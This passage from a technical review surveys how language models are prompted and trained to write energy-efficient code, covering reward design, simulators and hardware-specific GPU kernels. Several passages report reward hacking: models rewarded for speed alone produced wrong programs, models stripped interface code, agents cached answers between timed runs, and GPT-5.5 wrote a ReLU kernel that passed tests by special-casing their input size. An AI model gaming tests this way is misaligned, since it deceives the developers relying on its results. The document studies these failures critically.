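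All of these scores measure running time. An agent that gains speed by using more cores will save less energy than its score suggests.

### When to stop

A model's own judgement is a poor guide to when a program is finished. GPT-5.1 tended to stop too early on large projects, while the models that Wilson and colleagues tested kept editing short programs that already used the best method. A loop that uses measurements instead should keep the best correct program from any round and treat differences within the margin of error as ties. It can reasonably stop after one or two rounds without a measurable gain.

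A program can sometimes still be made faster after progress plateaus. In a small pilot, *PERFOPT-Bench* started a new session from a written summary of the earlier work and achieved further speedups after the first session had stopped.

Another round of revision can save at most the energy that the program still uses. The pair-sum program uses 0.008 joules per run after the first revision. If another round takes 145 joules, the low end of the earlier estimate for one answer, a revision that cut the program's energy use to zero would still need about 18,000 runs to break even. For BioJava, Peng, Gupte and colleagues estimate 0.3 watt-hours, or 1,080 joules, per call to the model and a break-even point of 226 runs for the whole optimisation. Those figures imply that the revised program still uses roughly 220 joules per run, so one more call that saved another 5 percent would break even after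 about 100 runs.

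## Training a model to write efficient code

Prompts, repeated samples and profiles leave the model unchanged, so a developer has to supply them again with every request. Training changes the model's parameters, the billions of numbers it uses to compute a score for each possible next token. In the pair-sum example, the model that favored the loop used the lookup table in 27 percent of its programs at temperature 1. If training swaps its scores for the loop and the table, 73 percent use the table, and the average energy falls from 0.73 joules per run to 0.27 without any special wording in the prompt. A prompt has to produce the same preference through its wording, which may also change other choices in the code, as when a tip about loops led models to adopt or abandon Python's built-in sort.

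Training for correctness alone doesn't seem to make a model prefer efficient code. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) rewarded Qwen 2.5 32B only for passing tests. Between steps 1,000 and 10,000 of training, the share of its programs that were correct rose from 49.2 to 54.8 percent, but the share that were both correct and in the faster half of human solutions fell from 22.2 to 21.1 percent.

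To learn to write efficient code, a model needs training that distinguishes efficient programs from inefficient ones. Researchers supply either pairs of programs that do the same job but differ in efficiency, or a reward that a script computes by running the model's code.

### Fine-tuning on efficient programs

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a chosen set of examples. It adjusts the model's parameters to make each next token in an example more likely. The model learns to imitate the examples, so what it learns depends on which ones are chosen.

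*Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits* (PIE, 2023) took its examples from programmers who had sped up their own contest solutions. The training set has 77,967 pairs of slow and fast C++ programs for 1,474 problems, and the test set has 978 pairs for 41 other problems. PIE also labels programs by speed, with 10/10 for the fastest tenth, 9/10 for the next tenth and so on. After training, the developer asks for a 10/10 program. The labels let a model learn from slow programs without treating them as examples to copy.

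*EffiCoder* (2024) applies best-of-N selection to training data. It collected programming tasks from nine public datasets, had several models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Coder, write solutions to each, ran them all, and kept the solution with the lowest running time and memory use. The sampling uses energy only once, since the model fine-tuned on these solutions is meant to write efficient programs at the first attempt.

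A model trained only to imitate examples can write faster code but lose correctness. Yang, Kang and colleagues (2024) make this criticism of PIE in *ACECode*. The examples also limit what the model can learn, because they contain only methods that the programmers or teacher models used. Feng, Xu and colleagues identify this fixed data as a bottleneck in *Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation*, and propose letting the model explore new programs during training instead.

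### Contrastive prompt tuning

Weidmann and Castor (2026), in *An Initial Exploration of Contrastive Prompt Tuning to Generate Energy-Efficient Code*, tried a form of training that needs much less computation and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. A model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, before processing it. Prompt tuning places a few extra vectors in front of the request and adjusts only those. They start as the vectors for the sentence "Generate energy-efficient code", and training changes them into vectors that match no words.

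The adjustment is contrastive, meaning that it depends on the difference between good and bad examples. In one version, the software takes a reference point for each problem, an efficient solution and an inefficient one, and measures the distances between their vectors:

loss = max(0, distance to efficient − distance to inefficient + margin)

If the distances to the efficient and inefficient solutions are 0.6 and 0.5 and the margin is 0.2, the loss is 0.3. Training lowers the loss by pulling the efficient solution closer and pushing the inefficient one away. The model writes no programs during this training, so it may learn to tell the two apart without becoming any more likely to write the efficient one.

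The training data had 3,548 entries in Python and 3,921 in C++, each with one efficient solution and several inefficient ones. Weidmann and Castor chose these solutions by running time and memory use, assuming that faster programs that used less memory would also use less energy. They tested three small models on 648 tasks in C++, Java and Python. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved.

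| Model | Plain prompt | Prompt asking for efficient code | Best tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 40.1 | 45.7 | 47.4 |
| Code Llama 7B | 38.4 | 43.2 | 52.0 |
| DeepSeek Coder 7B | 21.6 | 23.1 | 21.3 |

Much of Code Llama's gain came from Java. The original model repeated class definitions, so none of its programs for the easier Java problems compiled. The tuned model mostly stopped doing this.

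Tuning lowered energy use in eight of the 16 statistically significant comparisons with the original models and raised it in the other eight, with energy use ranging from 33 to 228 percent of the original. The best result, for DeepSeek Coder on hard C++ problems, is weak evidence because the original model solved only five of those 52 problems. Weidmann and Castor also compiled C++ without optimisation, and compiling with it might have removed some of the waste that tuning avoided. Their averages, however, make tuning look worse, because a program that halves its energy use and another that doubles it average to 125 percent of the original.

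### Rewards from running the code

Reinforcement learning replaces the examples with trial and error. A common version, called GRPO, repeats four steps:

1. The model writes a group of programs for one problem.
2. A script runs each program and gives it a reward.
3. The software subtracts the group's average reward from each program's reward.
4. It adjusts the model's parameters so that programs above the average become more likely and those below it less likely.

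The model can learn to write efficient code without being given efficient solutions. If one program in the group happens to use a lookup table and receives a higher reward than the others, the model becomes more likely to write lookup tables.

*ACECode* uses an older method, PPO, in which a second model estimates the expected reward, replacing the group average. Yang and colleagues trained four models with about 7 billion parameters on LeetCode problems. Their reference for each problem was the fastest of up to 15 popular human solutions. The trained models' programs ran faster than the original models' programs in 61 to 72 percent of cases, but typical running times fell by only 0.5 to 10.9 percent. Correctness also rose, from 49.2 to 56.4 percent for the model that gained most. The published percentages fit a test of about 126 problems, so the smallest gain, from 42.9 to 43.7 percent, is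 a single problem.

*Afterburner* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2025) compares fine-tuning, GRPO and preference training on one model, Qwen 2.5 3B. Preference training shows the model a better and a worse program and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. The model was trained to improve a program over several rounds, receiving measurements after each. Before this training, it solved 28.0 percent of test problems in one attempt, and its programs were on average faster than 12.4 percent of human solutions. The table shows the results after four rounds.

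| Training | Problems solved (%) | Human solutions beaten on running time (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, 58,833 examples | 48.3 | 26.6 |
| Preference training, 90,864 examples | 51.7 | 28.5 |
| GRPO, 984 problems | 57.0 | 40.8 |

By the tenth round, the GRPO version had reached 61.7 and 45.2 percent, while the fine-tuned version had hardly changed. If failed programs are counted as faster than 0 percent of human solutions, GRPO's working programs were faster than about 72 percent of human solutions after four rounds, compared with 55 percent for fine-tuning. GRPO's gain therefore doesn't come only from producing more correct programs.

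GRPO also made both very fast and very slow programs more common. After eight rounds, 8.0 percent of its programs were faster than every human solution, up from 0.7 percent for the original model, and 7.3 percent were slower than every human solution, up from 0.3 percent. Because the method depends on repeated rounds, generating each finished program still takes the inference energy of several answers.

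### Paying for efficiency only after correctness

Afterburner's reward adds separate scores for format, correctness and efficiency. *ACECode* instead makes the efficiency payment conditional on passing the tests:

- reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × min((r / t)^k, 1) if the program passes every test
- reward = −0.3 if it fails a test
- reward = −0.5 if it does not compile

Here t is the program's running time, r is the reference solution's running time, and k sets how steeply the reward falls for slow programs. Correct programs always score above 0.5 and wrong ones score at most −0.3, so a wrong program never scores higher than a correct one, however fast it is. To reward energy savings, a designer can replace the running times with energy use in joules.

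A sum of separate scores has no such protection. Suppose a careless designer rewards the pair-sum program with 0.3 for being correct plus up to 0.7 for low energy use:

reward = 0.3 × correct + 0.7 × min(r / e, 1)

The reference energy r is the table program's 0.008 joules, and e is the energy of the program under test. Compare this with *ACECode*'s rule, applied to energy with k = 1:

| Program | Joules per run | Added scores | Correctness first |
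|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table, correct | 0.008 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All pairs, correct | 1 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Returns the first two numbers without searching, wrong | almost 0 | 0.70 | −0.30 |

Suppose the model has not yet found the table method, and a group of four contains three all-pairs programs and one that returns the first two numbers. With added scores, the group average is 0.40. The wrong program is 0.30 above it and becomes more likely, while the correct ones are 0.10 below and become less likely. Putting correctness first reverses this, because the average is then 0.30, with the correct programs 0.20 above it and the wrong one 0.60 below. Adding the scores with equal weights of 0.5 barely helps, because the wrong program then scores 0.500 and the all-pairs program 0.504.

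Chambon and colleagues ran this comparison on real models, training Qwen 2.5 7B on about 1,000 Python contest problems under different rewards and testing it on 302 others. The last column counts correct programs that ranked among the fastest 30 percent of human solutions.

| Reward | Correct (%) | Correct and fast (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 46.9 | 9.3 |
| Speed only | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Correctness and speed, added | 35.8 | 15.1 |
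| Correctness first, then graded speed | 47.6 | 12.7 |
| All or nothing: correct and in the fastest 30 percent | 46.2 | 19.1 |

The model lost its ability to solve problems with the speed-only reward, and lost about a quarter of its correct programs with the added reward. A larger model, CWM 32B, lost much less with the added reward, solving 68.3 percent of problems instead of 70.2, probably because it wrote fewer wrong programs for the reward to encourage.

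The all-or-nothing reward worked better than the graded one, even though it gives the model less information. Chambon and colleagues attribute this to timing noise. Small differences in a graded reward can come from the machine instead of the program, and an all-or-nothing reward filters many of them out. When they timed unchanged code on the busy machines running the training, its rank among human solutions moved by 41 percentage points on average. They therefore timed programs on separate, isolated machines and wrote larger tests that ran longer.

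With all of this in place, CWM 32B's share of programs that were both correct and fast rose from 13.7 to 30.9 percent, while its correctness hardly changed. On LiveCodeBench, its typical program was faster than that of the correctness-trained version in 83 percent of comparisons. When the fastest of 20 programs from each model were compared, the speed-trained model's was faster 66 percent of the time, so sampling alone would not have matched the gain. However, correctness on these unfamiliar problems fell from 56.4 to 53.9 percent overall and from 29.8 to 25.8 percent on the hard ones.

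Training the 7-billion-parameter model once took eight servers, each with eight GPUs, about a day. If each server draws 10 kilowatts, that is 6.9 billion joules. Emami and colleagues measured 4,300 joules per solved problem for writing and revising code, so the same energy would produce about 1.6 million revised programs. Chambon and colleagues saw no particular difference in the length of the trained model's reasoning, so it uses no extra energy per answer. If each run of a generated program saves 0.05 joules, the savings equal the training energy after about 140 billion runs across everything the model writes, or 140,000 runs each of a million programs.

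### Green Tea and the simulated processor

*ACECode* rewarded shorter running times, as did Chambon and colleagues, and Afterburner rewarded lower time and memory use. In *Beyond the Need for Speed*, Rajput and Sharma (2026) trained a model on energy use, which they estimated with an architectural simulator. This software imitates the parts of a processor running a program and counts events such as arithmetic operations and memory accesses. An energy model then converts the counts into joules.

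With this simulator, Rajput and Sharma built Green Tea, a collection of 3.5 million evaluations across 1,474 C++ problems. PIE's training set has the same number of C++ problems, so they are probably the same ones. Rajput and Sharma first fine-tuned a model on pairs of programs that solve the same problem using different amounts of energy. They then trained it further with GRPO, using the simulator to score each new program the model wrote.

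They judged the result by Correctness-Adjusted Reduction in Energy Total (CARET), a score that measures the total energy the model's programs save and penalises the model for programs that no longer work. A simple rule with this effect could count each failed program as using the same energy as the program it was meant to replace. Suppose ten reference programs use 1 joule each, and the model writes six working programs that use 0.7 joules each and four that fail. Counting only the working programs gives a saving of 30 percent. Counting each failure as 1 joule gives a total of 8.2 joules and a saving of 18 percent, and counting each as 1.5 joules gives a 2 percent increase in energy use.

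Other scores are more lenient. *ECO* (2025), a system that prompts models to speed up existing code, gives any program that is wrong or slower than the original a speedup of exactly 1, so a broken program scores the same as an unchanged one.

On 143 problems not seen in training, the full pipeline achieved a CARET of 12.63 percent. This was nearly three times the result of fine-tuning alone, which implies that fine-tuning reached a little over 4 percent. Among the programs that worked, 58.4 percent used less energy than the human expert's solution. That share leaves out the programs that failed, so CARET is the better guide to what a developer would save.

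### Why Rajput and Sharma simulate

Measurements on physical hardware vary too much to serve as a training signal at this scale. PIE had already reported the same problem with running time. When it timed identical programs against each other on a real machine, the average "speedup" was 1.12, and the top 5 percent of pairs showed 1.91. In training, each false speedup would reward a program that is no better. A simulator gives the same result every time for a program that always does the same work.

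Simulations can also share a machine without affecting one another, whereas careful energy measurements must run alone. Seven one-second readings with three-second pauses take 28 seconds, so 3.5 million evaluations would take about three years on one reserved machine. Rajput and Sharma estimate that reproducing their work takes 263,000 CPU-hours. If nearly all of that is simulation, each evaluation takes about 4.5 minutes of processor time, and the whole set would take 30 years on one core or 11 days on a thousand.

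### Instructions per cycle

A simpler option would be to replace the energy model with a figure that processors already report, such as instructions per cycle (IPC), the average number of instructions a processor completes in each clock cycle. But Rajput and Sharma found that IPC misranked energy use on 67.8 percent of the problems.

The pair-sum programs show how this can happen. Suppose that checking a pair on the imaginary processor takes six instructions, which the processor overlaps and completes in two cycles, for an IPC of 3. A table operation takes 40 instructions and, because the processor often waits for memory, 40 cycles, for an IPC of 1. The all-pairs program's IPC is three times higher, but it executes 300 million instructions to the table program's 800,000 and uses 125 times as much energy. IPC measures how busy the processor is, not how much work the program gives it.

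Rajput and Sharma conclude that training needs direct energy simulation. Their result rules out IPC as a substitute, but running time is a stronger alternative, since ranking models by running time in PerfArena gave much the same order as ranking them by energy. The 67.8 percent disagreement is also between IPC and simulated energy, so it depends on how accurate the energy model is.

### What a simulator cannot show

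A simulator's results can be repeatable and still wrong, because it makes the same errors on every run. Training will teach the language model to exploit those errors. If the energy model underestimates the energy used by memory accesses, for example, the reward will favour programs with large tables, and every rerun will give the same falsely low energy figure. The 12.63 percent saving is in simulated joules, and the saving on a real server could be larger or smaller.

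A simulator imitates one processor design, usually without the heat, changing clock speeds and competing programs of a working server, and it may also leave out the disks and the network. Simulation is also slow, which limits the size of the tests. *OneDSE* (2025) cites about 75 minutes for gem5, the simulator that PIE used, to simulate 50 million instructions on one modern processor design. At that speed, the all-pairs program would take seven and a half hours on a list of 10,000 numbers and 4.5 minutes on a list of about 1,000. Small inputs can hide a poor method, as they did in the benchmarks that Le and colleagues examined.

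*Improving HPC Code Generation Capability of LLMs via Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead rewards a model with benchmark results from a real machine. These results reflect the machine's actual behaviour but include timing noise that simulation removes. The noise probably matters less for long-running scientific programs, because a fixed timing error is a smaller share of their measured running time. *RLPF* (2026) argues that raw speed measurements suit such specialised tasks but make an unstable reward for general programming, where problems differ widely in running time and a program that crashes gives almost no useful signal.

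### Higher scores without better programs

A model in training learns whatever raises its reward, including behavior its designers did not intend. The clearest example is the speed-only experiment, where fast programs were still rewarded although none of them solved a problem. In other cases the code passed the tests, as when coding agents stored answers between timed runs or PerfArena programs skipped the work being timed.

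Chambon and colleagues report that their speed-trained models tended to strip out class wrappers and other interface code, because the training tests accepted programs without it. The stripped programs run slightly faster, but software that relies on that interface can no longer call them. The researchers suggest training the model to preserve interfaces, or reminding it during training to follow instructions.

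Even the genuine speedups were narrower than one would expect from the scores. Chambon and colleagues had another model, GPT-OSS-120B, compare the fastest programs from the speed-trained and correctness-trained versions of CWM 32B and explain why the faster program in each pair was faster. In 47 percent of the 174 pairs it could classify, the speed-trained model's program was faster because it read input or wrote output more quickly. In another 34 percent, the speedup came from small savings such as tighter loops. In only 13 percent was the speed-trained model's program faster because its running time would grow more slowly with input size.

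Faster input handling helps in a contest, where programs read large blocks of text, but not in a function that receives its data already in memory. The best human solutions were still faster than the speed-trained model's best in 67 percent of the pairs with a clear winner, and more of their wins came from better mathematics and methods. Chambon and colleagues propose a reward that also depends on how a program became faster, because a reward based only on running time gives a quicker input routine the same credit as a new algorithm that saves the same time.

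## Fitting the code to a given hardware platform

A model that learns from measurements on one machine, real or simulated, learns what saves energy on that machine. Whether its programs save as much energy on other machines depends mostly on how they save it.

In the pair-sum problem, the lookup table replaces about 50 million steps with 20,000 for a list of 10,000 numbers. On the imaginary processor, one table operation takes as long as 20 pair checks. Suppose a second machine checks pairs just as fast but has slower memory, so a table operation takes as long as 60 checks. The table program is still about 40 times faster there. For a list of 150 numbers, however, the faster program depends on the machine. The all-pairs program takes 11 microseconds on both, while the table program takes 6 on the first and 18 on the second. A program tuned to switch to the table at 80 numbers, the best point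 on the first machine, would switch far too early on the second, where the best point is about 240.

### The same programs on a server, a PC and a Raspberry Pi

In *Generating Energy-Efficient Code via Large-Language Models* (2025), Apsan, Stoico and colleagues tested ways of prompting language models to write energy-efficient code. They chose nine difficult Python problems that all six of their models had solved. The models were GPT-4, ChatGPT and four openly available models with 33 or 34 billion parameters. Besides a plain prompt, the team tried four techniques: asking for energy-efficient code, describing the target machine, giving guidelines for efficient Python, and showing an inefficient program next to an efficient one.

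Together with human solutions, this produced 363 correct programs. The team ran each program on all three machines, taking 21 measurements and repeating the program's tests for about three minutes in each. The table shows the median energy per measurement in kilojoules. The number of repetitions differed between machines, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

| | Server (Intel Xeon, Python 3.8) | PC (Intel Core i9, Python 3.12) | Raspberry Pi (Arm, Python 3.11) |
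|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | 5.11 | 12.40 | 0.434 |
| Plain prompt | 5.79 | 8.68 | 0.460 |
| Request for efficient code | 5.83 | 8.58 | 0.445 |
| Description of the machine | 5.87 | 8.84 | 0.443 |
| Guidelines | 5.83 | 9.01 | 0.407 |
| Paired examples | 5.42 | 8.70 | 0.441 |

Apsan and colleagues report that human-written code was 16 percent more energy-efficient on the server and 3 percent more on the Raspberry Pi than code the models wrote from plain prompts, but the models' code was 25 percent more efficient on the PC. These percentages appear to come from averages; the medians in the table are 12, 6 and 30 percent. The difference on the Raspberry Pi was not statistically significant, but the reversal between the server and the PC is large by either measure.

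The experiment does not show what caused the reversal, because the machines differ in processor, memory, operating system and Python version. The Python version could matter, since newer interpreters speed up some operations more than others. But it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the Raspberry Pi's Python was almost as new as the PC's and human code did not fall behind there. Running one Python version on all three machines would have separated its effect from those of the other differences.

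The best prompt also changed with the machine. Judged by median energy use, the paired examples worked best on the server, the request for efficient code on the PC and the guidelines on the Raspberry Pi, saving 6, 1 and 12 percent respectively over the plain prompt. On the server, the guidelines and examples also led to a few extremely wasteful programs, one of which used 75 kilojoules. GPT-4 had responded to those prompts by importing NumPy, and loading this large numerical library probably used more energy than the library could save on such small tasks.

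A developer with more than seven years' experience in energy-efficient software also rewrote four of the nine human solutions, judging that the other five left little to improve. Apsan and colleagues report that this code beat every model by at least 17 to 30 percent on all three machines. Their medians suggest a narrower lead of 12 percent on the server, where the expert's code used 3.96 kilojoules and that of the closest model, Speechless Codellama, used 4.50. With the guidelines, Speechless Codellama beat the expert by 11 percent on the server and 5 percent on the Raspberry Pi. But a study that compares dozens of combinations of model and prompt on four problems will probably find a few that win by luck. Only the expert's code did well on every machine, which fits the idea that an expert removes work that no machine needs to do.

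### Why results agreed on a Mac and a PC

Another experiment seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *AI-Powered, But Power-Hungry?*, Solovyeva, Weidmann and Castor (2025) had GitHub Copilot, GPT-4o and o1-mini solve 53 hard LeetCode problems in Python, Java and C++. They measured the programs' energy use on a MacBook Air with Apple's M3 chip and on a Lenovo laptop with an Intel processor. For each model, the readings on the two machines correlated at 0.8 to 0.9. The researchers conclude that generated code is machine-agnostic, meaning that its efficiency does not depend on the machine.

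That conclusion is stronger than the correlation supports. Each correlation covers a model's solutions to many different problems, and a problem that takes a lot of work on one laptop also takes a lot on the other. The correlation could therefore be almost perfect even if the more efficient of two programs for the same problem were different on each laptop.

The table shows the energy use of the models' C++ programs as a percentage of that of highly rated human solutions. This comparison gives a better idea of which results carry over from one hardware platform to another.

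| Model | Intel laptop | Mac |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 176 | 139 |
| GPT-4o | 203 | 134 |
| GitHub Copilot | 232 | 177 |

The models' C++ used much more energy than the human code on both machines, and Copilot's used the most on both. However, the size of the gap differed greatly between the machines, and o1-mini and GPT-4o, whose results were close, swapped ranks.

Both studies can be right. A program with a better algorithm does less work on any machine, so it usually remains more efficient when moved to different hardware. When two programs use the same algorithm and differ only in details, such as which library they call or how they use memory, the more efficient one can depend on the processor or the interpreter. The human solutions in Apsan and colleagues' experiment were only 3 to 22 lines long, so many of the generated programs probably differed from them only in such details. Where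 the team did find programs with very high energy use, the main cause was nested loops and other poor methods.

The human C++ solutions had a much lower correlation between the two laptops, 0.461. Solovyeva and colleagues suggest that the programmers had tuned these solutions to their own machines. The experiment can't confirm this. It may also understate how much tuning matters, because the team compiled the code without optimisation. Much of a program's adaptation to its processor normally happens during compiler optimisation, so turning it off makes machines look more alike.

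### A program that gains on one processor and will not run on another

Vector instructions are a clear example of tuning that does not carry over to other hardware. *Large Language Models for Energy-Efficient Code* (Peng, Gupte and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype that preceded SysLLMatic, in which GPT-4o rewrote small C++ programs while another instance of the model commented on their energy readings. One program, spectral-norm, does calculations on a large matrix and originally used SSE instructions, which handle 128 bits at a time, or two 64-bit numbers. GPT-4o switched it to AVX2 instructions, which handle 256 bits, or four such numbers, although the prompt did not describe the machine.

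The best version ran in 87 milliseconds instead of 176 and used 15 joules instead of 31. Both versions drew about 175 watts, so the whole energy saving came from finishing sooner. The processor fetched and decoded about half as many instructions to do the same arithmetic.

Other attempts at the same program used up to 342 joules, 11 times as much as the original, so the saving depended on measuring the versions and keeping the best. Ordinary compiler optimisation raised the original's energy to 57 joules, a strange result that Peng and colleagues do not explain. On three of the other five programs, the compiler-optimised version used about a sixth to a quarter of the energy of the model's best version.

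The new program works only on processors that have AVX2. He, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *SimdBench*, a set of 136 tasks that test whether models can write vector code, describe the main families of vector instructions:

| Instructions | Processor family | Bits per instruction |
|---|---|---|
| SSE | x86 (Intel and AMD) | 128 |
| AVX and AVX2 | x86 | 256 |
| AVX-512 | Some x86 | 512 |
| Neon | Arm | 128 |
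| SVE | Some Arm | 128 to 2,048, depending on the chip |
| RVV | RISC-V | Depends on the chip |

C++ programmers use these instructions through functions whose names differ between families. The function that adds two groups of 32-bit numbers is `_mm256_add_ps` in AVX and `vaddq_f32` in Neon. An Arm compiler doesn't support the AVX function, so the new spectral-norm would not compile on the Raspberry Pi or the M3 Mac. On an old Intel processor without AVX2, it could compile but would crash at the first unsupported 256-bit instruction. Even with AVX2, a program may gain little if it spends most of its time waiting for memory.

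A developer can avoid the crash by keeping a plain version of the code in the program and having the program check the processor when it starts. SVE and RVV programs don't fix the vector length, so one program can use whatever width the chip has.

He et al. tested 18 language models and found lower success rates for vector code than for ordinary code with all five instruction families (SSE, AVX, Neon, SVE and RVV). The best model, DeepSeek-R1, solved an average of 75.4 percent of the vector tasks in five attempts. Most failures with SSE, AVX and Neon were logic errors, while the main problem with the newer SVE and RVV was that models called functions that did not exist. Correct vector code was often faster than plain code that the compiler had vectorised automatically.

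### Power readings on two graphics processors

A developer can also let the model learn about the machine from measurements. *LASSI-EE* (Dearing, Tao and colleagues, 2025) rewrites scientific programs for graphics processors, using power readings from the GPU that will run them. Before the first rewrite, a model summarises the programming guide for that GPU and plans its changes. The system then repeats the usual loop of repair, measurement and revision until several rounds bring no improvement. It reads the GPU's power every 10 milliseconds, subtracts idle power and gives the model the resulting energy figures. Another model compares the outputs of the old and new programs and rejects versions that behave differently.

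The team used OpenAI's o4-mini for 20 smaller programs and GPT-5 for two longer ones of up to 2,394 lines. They ran the system 30 times per program on each of two platforms, an AMD MI100 and an NVIDIA A100, for a total of 1,320 trials, with the compiler at full optimisation. The table shows average percentage changes for some of the programs.

| Program | MI100: energy | MI100: time | A100: energy | A100: time |
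|---|---|---|---|---|
| segment-reduce (adding up groups of data) | −34 | −65 | −53 | −78 |
| jacobi (solving equations) | −27 | −42 | −47 | −42 |
| miniMDock (molecular docking) | −28 | −23 | −40 | −52 |
| lid-driven-cavity (fluid flow) | −10 | −14 | −24 | −16 |
| XSBench (particle transport) | −6 | −21 | −9 | +6 |
| entropy | −83 | 0 | −3 | −1 |
| All 22 programs | −36 | −30 | −34 | −26 |

The reductions of 36 and 34 percent cover only trials in which the new program passed the check and used less energy. When the team counted every failed or unhelpful trial as no saving, the expected reduction was 29 percent for one attempt and 48 percent for the best of three. A single request to the same model, without measurements or repairs, gave a reduction of 10.5 percent.

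Most of the energy saving came from shorter running time, which fell by 28 percent on average, while power fell by 7 percent. Segment-reduce drew about twice as much power on both GPUs after the rewrite but finished so much sooner that it still used less energy. On the A100, XSBench ran slightly slower after the rewrite but used less energy, so a system that measured only running time would have counted the rewrite as a failure.

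The two averages are close, but individual programs' savings differed between the two GPUs. The most extreme case, entropy, is the least reliable. On the MI100 it used only 1.6 joules above idle before the rewrite and 0.3 after, an average of less than a watt, so a small error in the idle power could account for the whole change. Without entropy, the averages would be 34 percent on the MI100 and 35 percent on the A100. Jacobi used more than a thousand joules on each GPU, so its savings of 27 and 47 percent are better evidence that the gain depends on the machine.

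Dearing and colleagues also found that, of about 3,500 different optimisations the model made, only 3.5 percent had identical code on both GPUs, which they take as a sign that the system adapts to the device. But the AMD programs use the HIP programming interface and the NVIDIA programs use CUDA, so the same optimisation often looks different in code. For example, reserving a block of memory for fast transfers uses `hipHostMalloc` in HIP and `cudaHostAlloc` in CUDA. A stronger test would translate each GPU's best program into the other's language and run it there. If the translated program saved less energy than the one written for that GPU, the difference would measure how much the tuning mattered.

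Jacobi saved 568 joules per run on the A100, far more than the 0.02 to 0.06 joules saved on short exercises in Emami and colleagues' six winning configurations. The team could not measure the inference energy of OpenAI's models, but even if one trial used 100,000 joules, about 180 runs of jacobi would offset it. A trial also keeps the GPU busy for much of its 22 minutes on the A100 or 38 on the MI100, which would increase the number of runs needed.

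### Kernels for graphics processors

Most work on hardware-specific code concerns GPU kernels, small programs that run operations such as matrix multiplication on a graphics processor. These studies measure speed, not energy. *KernelBench* (2025) tests whether models can write kernels that run faster than PyTorch, a standard machine learning library, on 250 tasks. Speedups were similar across GPUs for kernels that perform a single operation, but differed more for kernels that combine several. On tasks of the second kind, the same DeepSeek-R1 kernels beat PyTorch 36 percent of the time on an NVIDIA L40S GPU and 47 percent of the time on an NVIDIA A10G.

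Code written by experts can also lose efficiency on new hardware. *KernelBench* cites FlashAttention-2, a widely used kernel for language models, which had 47 percent lower hardware utilization on NVIDIA's H100 than on the older A100. Its successor for the H100 is an entirely different algorithm, so changing a few settings would not have been enough.

By mid-2026, models wrote correct kernels far more often, but much of their apparent speed advantage disappeared against a fair baseline. Recent NVIDIA GPUs have matrix-multiplication units called Tensor Cores, which PyTorch uses for ordinary 32-bit numbers only if the user changes a setting. *KernelBench* left this setting off, so a kernel could look much faster than PyTorch just by turning it on. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) turned it on for PyTorch too, discarded kernels that failed on new inputs, and tested seven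 models on NVIDIA's H200. The best model, GPT-5.5, fell from 1.43 times PyTorch's speed to 0.88 times, and none of the seven beat PyTorch on average. GPT-5.5 still beat it on 52 percent of the single-operation tasks. These tests were run in May 2026, and stronger models have since been released.

One rejected kernel shows why the new inputs were necessary. It had to compute ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The original tests contained no negative numbers, so GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned its input unchanged whenever the input was the size used in the test. The kernel passed and appeared to be 374 times faster than PyTorch.

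Models have more trouble writing working code for GPUs from makers other than NVIDIA, even in a language designed to run on many chips. *KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested models and coding agents on the same 110 operations on chips from NVIDIA, Moore Threads, Hygon, Iluvatar CoreX and two unnamed companies. All the kernels were in Triton, a language whose compiler can target different makers' chips. An agent called AutoKernel wrote correct kernels for 87 percent of the operations on NVIDIA and 25 percent on Iluvatar CoreX. The drop has at least two possible causes. Models have seen much less code for the smaller makers' chips, and those companies' compilers and libraries are less complete, so a sound kernel may fail there.

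A fast kernel doesn't always make a whole application faster. *KForge* (2026), a system that generates kernels for four accelerators, tests them inside complete models because the software that runs those models already merges and tunes operations automatically. A kernel that beats PyTorch when tested alone may replace something this software already does well.

### Small devices and unfamiliar chips

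The evidence on small devices comes mainly from the Raspberry Pi, which was used in the Code Llama experiment and in Apsan and colleagues' study. A Raspberry Pi runs Linux and Python, and the one in Apsan and colleagues' study had 8 gigabytes of memory, so it resembles a slow PC more than a microcontroller, the kind of chip found in a thermostat or a sensor. A microcontroller may have only kilobytes of memory and no operating system, so a program has to fit before its speed matters. The lookup table for 10,000 numbers might not fit, which would make the all-pairs program the only choice.

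Code that a model writes for an unfamiliar chip can also look suited to the hardware but not work. In *SuperCode*, a project on sustainable computing for radio astronomy, Broekema and van Nieuwpoort (2024) asked Qwen 2.5 Coder 14B for a signal filter in assembly language for RISC-V processors with vector instructions. The program used the right instructions but made no sense. The researchers got essentially the same result from the other models they tried, though this was a single request and stronger models have since been released.

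The same researchers also describe how moving one part of the LOFAR radio telescope's software from a supercomputer to a GPU cluster cut its estimated electricity use from 338 to 51 megawatt-hours a year. This 6.6-fold reduction is larger than almost any achieved by rewriting code for a fixed machine in the studies above.

### Naming the machine in the prompt

Several systems describe the chip in their prompts. *Towards Automated Kernel Generation in the Era of LLMs* lists CUDA-LLM, which supplies the cache size and the number of threads that a GPU runs in step, and SwizzlePerf, which supplies details of how the chip lays out data in memory. These systems also use measurements or restrict the model's choices, so their results can't isolate the effect of the description. Three other studies compared prompts with and without a description, and the average effect was close to zero.

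Apsan and colleagues' comparison is the only one of the three that measured energy. The hardware description made no significant difference on any machine, and the effect sizes were almost zero (0.014, 0.009 and −0.011 on a scale from −1 to 1). They write that all the special prompts differed significantly from the plain one on the Raspberry Pi, but their statistics contradict this for the hardware description. The test was also weaker than it could have been. The team wrote a separate description for each machine, but ran all the resulting programs on all three and reported a single figure for the prompt on each machine. The Raspberry Pi figure therefore seems to combine programs written for the Raspberry Pi with those written for the server and the PC. Python also hides most of the hardware, which left little for the description to change.

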